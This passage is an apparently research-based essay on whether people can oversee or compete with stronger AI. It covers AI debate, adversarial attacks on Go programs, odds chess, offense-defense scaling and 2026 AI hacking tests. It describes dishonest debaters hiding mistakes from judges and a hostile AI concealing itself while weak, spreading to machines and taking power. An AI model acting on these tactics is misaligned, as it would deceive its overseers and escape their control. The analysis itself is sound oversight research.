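1. The judge asks for the total over y alone, as a straight-line formula in x. The true formula is 4x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To match the claim, the prover has to give a false formula, such as 5x.
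2. The judge picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 7. The false formula gives 35 and the true one gives 28. The prover must now defend the claim that 7 + 14y adds up to 35 when y is 0 and 1.
3. The judge asks for a straight-line formula in y, checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 35, picks a random y between 0 and 100, and works out x + 2xy directly to see whether it fits.

Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so a false formula passes each random check with probability at most 1/101. The prover's chance of passing both checks is below 2%, and the judge can make it as small as necessary by choosing from a larger range. A real game has many more variables, but the number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of ways the game could go.

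In principle, a weak player could play Hex perfectly with help from someone untrustworthy, by asking for a winning move and then demanding an interactive proof that the resulting position is won. However, to give that proof, the helper has to do a calculation that covers the entire game, which a program that merely plays Hex very well could not do.

### Watching two equals argue

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the judge's random questions with an opponent. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE.

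For example, if one debater says that Red can win from a certain Hex position and the other denies it, they can play the position out. The judge needs only to know the rules and recognize a completed chain. The debater who is right has a winning strategy and will win if they can find it. If the other debater is the better player, the judge may reach the wrong conclusion.

The same difficulty arises outside games. In a debate about a long argument, one side breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other picks a weak point to examine next. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into pieces that nobody can resolve. An honest opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to say where. This also happened in earlier experiments with debate.

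In the debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater, the prover Alice, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. If Alice has hidden a mistake so well that even she can't find it, Bob can assign low probabilities without locating it, and Alice can't reliably show that any of them is wrong.

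They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice while using not much more computing than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. For example, if an argument needs all of its 100 independent steps and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. The protocol would reject this argument even if every step were true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

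The theorem also covers fewer questions than the 2018 result. It concerns questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check step by step. For a general Hex position, no known proof of who wins is short enough to use.

### Debate with current models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

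The main measure, a score out of 100, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score in three of five pairings of models. The gain was 14 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Gemini 3 Flash judge, about 16 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an Opus 4.5 judge, and 7 or 14, depending on the prompt, with two Qwen models. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings. Where debate helped, judges mostly stopped accepting wrong answers, and the rate of such mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

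Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with a theory in which debaters gradually narrow a dispute to one checkable point.

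The critics and proposers were also free to argue for what they believed. The experiment therefore shows that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but it doesn't test debate against a model that is trying to deceive. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and less when the judge already had all the information. One comparison of several kinds of oversight found that debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

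### Contests without written rules

Pairing strategies and interactive proofs depend on complete rules. A pairing fails if the opponent makes a move that has no partner, and an interactive proof needs an exact formula. Neither applies to a struggle for markets or territory, though interactive proofs may help with well-defined parts of one, such as checking a calculation done by a rival's computer.

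Copying whoever did better requires much less. A player has to see what the rival did, tell who came out ahead, and have the same options. Two similar companies setting prices in the same market may nearly meet these conditions. But a player who follows this rule can still fall behind by one round's gain, which might be enough to decide a contest for a decisive advantage. Contests between attackers and defenders may also contain cycles in which each method loses to another, and an imitator could then keep losing.

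Multiplicative weights can work with a list of advisers or plans instead of complete strategies. An investment fund could weight 1,000 trading methods by their daily results and would need 1,382 trading days, about five and a half years, to come within 0.05 of the best one. The fund can work out what each method would have earned if its own trades hardly affect prices. A government can't do this with 1,000 foreign policies, because it sees only the results of the one it follows. Coming close to the best listed method may not be enough if a rival has one that isn't on the list.

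Debate could apply most widely, because the theory treats human judgement as a source of answers to narrow questions. The answers must be reliable, but nobody has to write down the rules behind them. People could use debate to decide whether to accept a plan from an AI they don't fully trust, though they would still need one AI able to produce a good plan and another able to find its flaws. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and puzzles because a computer can check the answers, and they leave open whether debate would help as much with questions whose answers a computer can't check.

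## What contests between people and stronger game programs show

For decades, people have played board games against programs far stronger than themselves. These contests provide evidence on two questions that divide Christiano's critics from his defenders: whether people can use what a stronger AI discovers, and how large a head start makes up for a gap in skill.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

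In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and capturing groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run that copy on any position to see which move KataGo favoured, but had no access to the numbers inside its network.

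The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained another adversary against the corrected program.

The new adversary starts by placing a small group of stones for KataGo to surround. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary slowly encloses from outside and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

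The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that already makes KataGo much stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so the results of Go games do not always fit a single ranking of players.

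Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned the method. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. It took a computer to find the weakness, although a person could then exploit it easily. Copying KataGo's moves would not have worked. The researchers also tested a program that answers each move with its mirror image across the board's diagonal, and it had little success once KataGo used even a little look-ahead search.

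### Attempts to repair the programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games at the search setting where it had once won 97%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

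- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples to its training. An adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version that searched less.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and did this nine times. The last adversary won 42% of games against the last KataGo at the deep search setting, after using about a quarter as much computing power in training.
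- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a new Go program on the type of network that language models use. An adversary won 78% of games against it.

These defences made attacks harder. A new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at a low search setting won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. Defending against one known attack also took few resources. But each defence failed against small variations, such as a ring of another size, which a person could have handled as easily as the original. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed these attacks among the known imperfections of superhuman Go programs.

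### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Pelrine learned to beat a program without learning to play as it does. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people new chess ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the list of numbers in one layer of its network at step t of a preferred line, and b<sub>t</sub> the corresponding list for a rejected line. A concept is a third list, v, that satisfies

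v · a<sub>t</sub> ≥ v · b<sub>t</sub> at every step t,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The list v then measures something that the preferred line has at least as much of as the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The method looks for a v with few entries other than zero, so that it captures one idea and not many.

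Most of the lists found this way were useless for teaching. To test them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one, trained it on examples of a concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them too well for them to count as new.

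Four of the world's best grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

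Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it directly. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens the opponent's king, and in one continuation it lets AlphaZero give up its queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

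The gains are encouraging but come from only four people and about a hundred answers. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the second set and then chose another. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they still missed more than half of its moves.

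Professional Go players have had a decade to learn from superhuman programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, after the program AlphaGo defeated a top professional. It has since stayed well above its pre-2008 level and close to that of a strong program. Players therefore seem to have learned to leave more fights open at once, though AlphaGo can't explain all of the rise, which began before it. Players still make more mistakes as these fights build up, whereas the programs' error rates stay low.

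In a recent case from mathematics, people reworked an AI's discovery much faster. After OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described. They had the complete, computer-checked proof to work from.

In each of these cases, people had the AI's games, solutions or proof to study. A rival in a contest for power would try to hide its methods, as hedge funds do. The results are therefore evidence that people can often use a stronger AI's discoveries once they have seen them, but not that people will see them in time.

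### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, likened humanity's fight against a superhuman AI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster. In 2023 the blogger titotal questioned this comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, using games played at odds, in which the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Chess players have long given odds to even out unequal games.

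Chess strength is measured in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. The blogger estimated their own rating at about 1100 and that of the program Stockfish at 3549, which gives the blogger roughly one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game.

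The blogger lost only one game in ten when Stockfish was missing its queen, and won two of the first four when it was missing two bishops. When Stockfish was missing a rook, the blogger lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to win one. Stockfish won every game when it was missing one knight.

The blogger tried to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

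titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a much more intelligent opponent, and that people might have such an advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early. The experiment involved one player and few games, and Stockfish was a poor opponent for the purpose. Like most chess programs, it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. Against such an opponent, a player without a queen loses whatever happens, so Stockfish has little reason to prefer a trap that would fool a human to a solid move that wouldn't.

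### Programs trained to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is a free program based on AlphaZero's design. Its volunteers first gave it a setting that assumes a weaker opponent. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they later trained separate networks for particular handicaps, and these networks were much stronger.

*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that searching further ahead improved these programs only up to a point, beyond which they began to play like ordinary chess engines, which are worse at odds games. A new search method dealt with this. In queen-odds tests with the same amount of search, it won 58% of games, compared with 35% for the old method, and it added about 150 Elo points to the programs' ratings against people online.

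Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's second-ranked player, played 16 fast games in May 2025 against the version that gives up a knight. He won the first, drew two and lost thirteen, losing the match 14–2. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring only 4% in 80 games against the same version without a single win, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*.

Nakamura then tried rook odds and lost this match too, by 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. He had earlier drawn a match against the version that gives up its queen, at an even faster speed. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the programs, says that they do well partly because they avoid even exchanges, the method that had beaten Stockfish. A side that is behind in material is better off at 9 to 8 than at 5 to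 4.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports more results at rook odds. In fast games against top-50 players between February and December 2025, the period of Nakamura's match, the program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

The same article describes a slower test on 29 November 2025, when players at a club in Jerusalem competed for prize money with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The program played at its usual fast pace, in up to 12 games at once on one home computer. At rook odds it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents were much weaker than Nakamura, with an average rating of 2166, though many were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

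The people who won in Jerusalem simplified the position and played very accurately. Every winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost with scores above 90%.

In 2026 Kaufman offered a $300 prize for beating a program that gives up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. To win, titled players had to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). At first they had three minutes for a whole game, and the program scored more than 86% over the first 300 games against strong opponents. Kaufman then gave them an extra second per move. After several more days and hundreds of games, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The runner-up lost 32–25, and nobody else came close.

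The table gives the scores, counting draws as half a point.

| Program gives up | Opponent | Human's time | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Top-50 players | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
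| Queen for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

A second challenge, at two-knight odds, began on 21 March 2026. To win, a player had to finish ahead overall and win at least ten games, with three minutes a game and no extra time. Kaufman expected that only one of the very best players could do it. This handicap was much easier for people at slow speed. In five two-knight games in Jerusalem, mostly against lower-rated players, the program won one, drew three (one because of a computer crash) and lost one.

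### What more time is worth

The program plays quickly whatever the time limit, so a slower game helps only the human. At rook odds, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Long thinking time therefore helped its opponents by about 600 Elo points, somewhat more than the usual gain of about 500 from playing slow rather than fast chess. The two ratings come from games against different groups of players, so the difference is only a rough estimate.

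Adding one second per move lowered the queen-for-knight program's Elo rating by more than 100 points. Players who beat it usually needed more than 70 moves, and over 70 moves the extra second adds 70 seconds to a three-minute allowance, nearly 40% more time. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, guessed that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make an even match for Nakamura at knight odds.

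After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that in slow games, players rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds and players rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. The best players are rated well above both figures. If he is right, they would win slow games at these odds, though the programs have improved quickly and may keep improving.

### Winning from a lost position

Nobody has solved chess, but when the program starts a rook down, the value of the game, meaning the result when both sides play as well as possible, is almost certainly a win for the human. The program still scored 75% against some of the best players alive.

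A long game gives people many chances to make a decisive mistake. If a player avoids one on 99% of moves, independently each time, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or about 49%. At 97% a move, it is about 12%. The program can therefore win without a strategy that beats every opponent, as long as it reaches positions where this opponent is likely to make such a mistake before the extra rook decides the game.

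This is Shannon's point about the beginner and the grandmaster, except that here the weaker player has a large material advantage. Even if a valid strategy-stealing argument proved that humanity's position against an AI was theoretically won, people could still lose. An AI in a theoretically lost position might also have good reason to play on.

The weaker side can still win if its starting advantage is large enough. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 normal games of chess describes taking about ten attempts to beat a program that had given up both bishops and both knights. The program had so few pieces left that the player could check each of its possible moves for danger.

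According to the post, online results probably overstate the programs' strength. People who start winning tend to stop or take on a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying, and many play too fast because the program plays fast. Prize money and serious play in Jerusalem reduced this problem, but the program still had an advantage.

### How computing power turns into wins

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much a head start in computing power helps in Hex, rather than the head start in pieces that odds games give. He trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero's method on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play one another. The two versions in each pair moved first equally often.

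Over the range where programs were still improving, training with ten times as much computing power added about 500 Elo points, which is an expected score of about 95% by the formula above. Training with twice as much added about 150 points, for an expected score of about 70%, which Jones describes as roughly two wins in three.

Jones noticed that a very simple game produces nearly the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and whoever has the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with c units against an opponent with d wins with probability

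c / (c + d).

With twice as much computing power, the chance of winning is 2/3. Jones suggested that playing Hex might amount to picking from a pool of strategies whose size depends on computing power, but said the matching figures could be a coincidence.

In this simple game, people with 99% of the computing power would win 99% of the time, the same share that a majority of 99 against 1 gets under Taylor's theorem. This holds only if both sides use their computing power equally well. If an AI with 1% used each unit 99 times as effectively as people did, it would win half the time.

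More computing power stops helping once a program plays perfectly. Jones's programs reached perfect play on a nine-by-nine board after less than three hours of training on one graphics card, and each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed by about seven. So a small lead matters less in a simple contest, where everyone can reach perfect play, than in a complicated one. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, another small board game. Real conflicts, however, are very different from both games.

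The Go adversary also doesn't fit the pattern. It used about 14% as much computing power in training as KataGo, so the simple formula predicts that it would win 12% of games, but it won 97%. Jones's programs all learned to play well in general, while the adversary learned to beat one opponent that couldn't change. A side that knows its rival's weaknesses may therefore need far fewer resources than the formula predicts.

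### From board games to real power

titotal acknowledged that chess leaves out much of what would favour a more intelligent side in a real conflict. Chess has no secrets, no new technology and nobody to persuade or bribe. A reader added that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to use their head start. Another feature of chess favours the machine, however. A chess program doesn't depend on its opponent for electricity, whereas an AI in its early stages would depend on people for power and hardware.

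The odds programs had also played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and their developers adjusted them along the way. An AI that tried to seize power might get only one attempt, with nothing similar to practice on. Nine losses in 59 games is a good result in chess, but a 15% chance of defeat might deter an AI that expected people to shut it down if it failed. People would have just as little practice, and a single defeat could be worse for them.

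How much a head start helps also depends on who receives it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a strong master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Grandmasters know how to use an extra rook, but governments facing an AI for the first time might not know which of their advantages mattered or how to use them. In that case, those advantages would help them less than a comparison of resources suggests.

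The Go results also have limits. Wang and colleagues wrote that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their adversary could train against a fixed copy of its opponent. People will probably have such a copy of an AI they built, but perhaps not of a rival's AI. If the rival's AI kept learning, it might correct its mistakes after the first loss. But Pelrine learned the attack from game records alone, and the attack also worked against programs the adversary had never trained against.

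Odds matches differ from Christiano's scenario mainly in that people may not use a chess program of their own. He assumes they have AI as capable as any rival's, and a player with Stockfish's help would almost certainly win with an extra rook. The matches are a better guide to what happens if people's AI is weaker than their rival's. Kaufman found that programs trained to imitate people did about as well against the odds programs as people of the same strength. Trusted AI that makes human-like mistakes might therefore lose a large head start much as a grandmaster does.

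## Whether equal access to AI favours attack or defence

Even if people have AI as good as any rival's, as Christiano assumes, they may never get to use it. Suppose 99 people and one AI each have a button that disables everyone else's button and seizes all their property. The game is symmetric, and every player knows that the best strategy is to press first. If all 100 press as fast as they can and are equally quick, the 99 people together expect 99% of the total, as in Taylor's theorem. If the people wait to see whether the AI attacks, they expect nothing, because their buttons no longer work once the AI has pressed its own.

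If every player also has a cheap shield that blocks the button, a player who copies a rival's new weapon a year late loses little, because the shield protects them in the meantime. Whether copying helps therefore depends on how hard it is to defend compared with attacking, and on how much the attacker gains by going first. An extra weapon can also harm its owner by frightening a rival into striking early, unlike an extra stone in Hex, which never harms its owner.

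In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) set aside the advantage of going first and study how much a given investment achieves in attack and in defence.

### When both sides invest more

Earlier analysts often treated the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. On this view, if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, favouring the attacker at first and the defender later.

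One of their two main examples is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could repair it don't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The defender misses a fraction (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the number that only the attacker knows is on average

S = A × (N − D)/N.

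The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws. The last column shows how many flaws an attacker would have to find to expect that the defender has missed one of them.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Finds needed to expect one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort gives the attacker more flaws to use. Past the halfway point, more effort gives the attacker fewer, because the defender misses fewer.

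A ground invasion follows the same pattern in their other model, because the attacker can concentrate its forces while the defender has to cover the whole border. Suppose the border has ten points, each side can fit at most one unit at a point, and defenders destroy twice their own number. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 of a unit at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, and 0.6 of each gets through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to destroy a full attacking unit, so nothing gets through.

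Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. Full coverage of a point must stop an attack there, and the defender must have the resources for full coverage everywhere. At lower levels of spending, the defence must have gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably never reaches full coverage. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through when 10 missiles meet 10 interceptors, and ten get through when 100 meet 100. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

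AI that makes software flaws easier to find has the same effect as more effort on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected it to help attackers at first, and to help defenders later if they could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also thought that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Equal access to AI could strengthen this effect. If both sides ran the same system and found the same 50 flaws, the defender would repair all of them and the attacker would have none left, whereas the attacker would have 25 left if the defender had found only half of them.

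In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, although in practice somebody still has to write and install a repair. The averages can also mislead. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing the one the defender missed, so when one flaw is enough to win, the defender has gained almost nothing by finding the other 99.

### One opening among many

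Some people who study AI takeover have generalised this worry into a claim they call the "single domain theorem". They argue that if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for taking over the world, it defeats the whole defence, however strong the defence is in other domains. These domains might include hacking, persuasion and the invention of new weapons.

The claim is true almost by definition, since "sufficient" means that the attacker needs nothing else, but it doesn't establish that any domain is sufficient. Its proponents also rated the balance between attack and defence in several domains, but called the ratings speculative. They thought attack had a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. They were unsure about mass persuasion, though they leaned toward attack, and thought the balance in physical defence depended on the circumstances.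 They had no clear answer for the persuasion of individuals or for competition over economic resources.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is sceptical that new technology moves the balance much. Part of the evidence is that a graph of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Attacking may be easy and still cause no deaths, for instance because the threat of retaliation deters anyone from doing it.

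Holding every domain is harder than holding any one of them. If there are 20 sufficient domains and defenders hold each with probability 0.99, independently of the others, they hold all 20 with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82. To hold all 20 with probability 0.99, they would have to hold each with probability 0.9995. If 0.99 were the probability of holding each domain for a single year, and it never improved, they would have about a 13% chance of holding all 20 for ten years.

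Failures might not be independent, since defenders who relied on the same AI in every domain could fail in all of them at once. This dependence changes the result less than one might expect. With a 1% risk of failure in each of 20 domains, the chance of defending them all is 0.80 if no two ever fail together and 0.99 if they always fail together.

It matters more whether defenders can find and close an opening before the attacker has finished using it. If they do so nine times out of ten, the chance of losing each domain falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and all 20 hold with probability 0.98. Long attacks also give defenders more chances. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, the attacker finishes unnoticed only about 11% of the time. But detection helps little if one quick step does irreversible harm.

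### Whether defenders can act as freely

Proponents of the single domain theorem also argue that defenders have to obey the law and attackers don't. A defensive AI would work for a company or government that was liable for its actions. It might need permission to enter someone else's computer to shut down a hostile AI. Meanwhile, the hostile AI could spread to any machine it could break into and pay helpers with stolen money. But acting legally also has advantages, including money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. A government can also change the rules.

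In computer security, the law seems to be only part of the problem. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, mainly because of organizational politics. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* also reports his warning that defenders who imitate attackers' use of AI agents risk breaking things. The NCSC therefore suggests automating the least risky actions first, which often means the AI advises a person instead of acting on the system itself.

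Defenders who hurry can do damage. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* suggests that companies and agencies rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks caused a recent series of outages that affected banks and American air traffic control. An attacker doesn't have to care whether the system it breaks into still works afterwards. So even if both sides have the same AI, the defender may have to use it more slowly.

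### Computer security in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, without human help, in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in. An older OpenAI model never succeeded, and no model had completed AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network until April. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run with the newer Astra model as $168. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to complete the hardest test that year.

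The network had automated protection but no active defenders, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models better access than intended. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about AI attackers but very little about how often a working security team would catch one. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organizations' networks on their own.

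Real attacks have mostly been less sophisticated. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attacks using AI had increased since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that the tools began as legitimate programs for defenders to test their own systems.

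None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks AI leaves less room for error to organizations that neglect basic security, but doesn't think it has made established practices obsolete. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency expects AI to become the best defence eventually, but wants basic security to come first while AI defences mature. The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 also show mostly familiar methods. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

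A careful defender therefore probably still had the advantage against most of the attacks the NCSC described. But many organizations are not careful, and AI makes them easier to find. Security firms are overwhelmed with requests from clients facing AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report that TechRadar summarizes.

Breaches could rise because attacks became more common, even if each attack became less likely to succeed. If attacks became twenty times as common and half as likely to succeed, there would be ten times as many breaches. According to TechRadar, some hackers now have more victims than they can handle. When one American company offered to give in to its attackers' demands, they replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait.

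A contest for a decisive advantage would also depend more on the best-protected targets, such as weapons and the most advanced AI, than on the average company. TechRadar reports that an AI-assisted breach of the CIA and other American intelligence agencies didn't reach the most critical information. This is one case, reported second-hand, but it fits the idea that inner defences can hold after outer ones fail.

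### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried to help defenders by giving them new models first. After finding that its Claude Mythos model was extremely good at hacking, Anthropic restricted access so that governments, large technology companies and banks could secure their systems, as Tidy reported in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, thought such tools could improve security overall, provided they were themselves secure.

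Defenders have used AI models to find flaws. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for errors in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes a month of defensive scans of code at nine government organizations. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that AI also helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, prompting urgent repairs by governments and companies.

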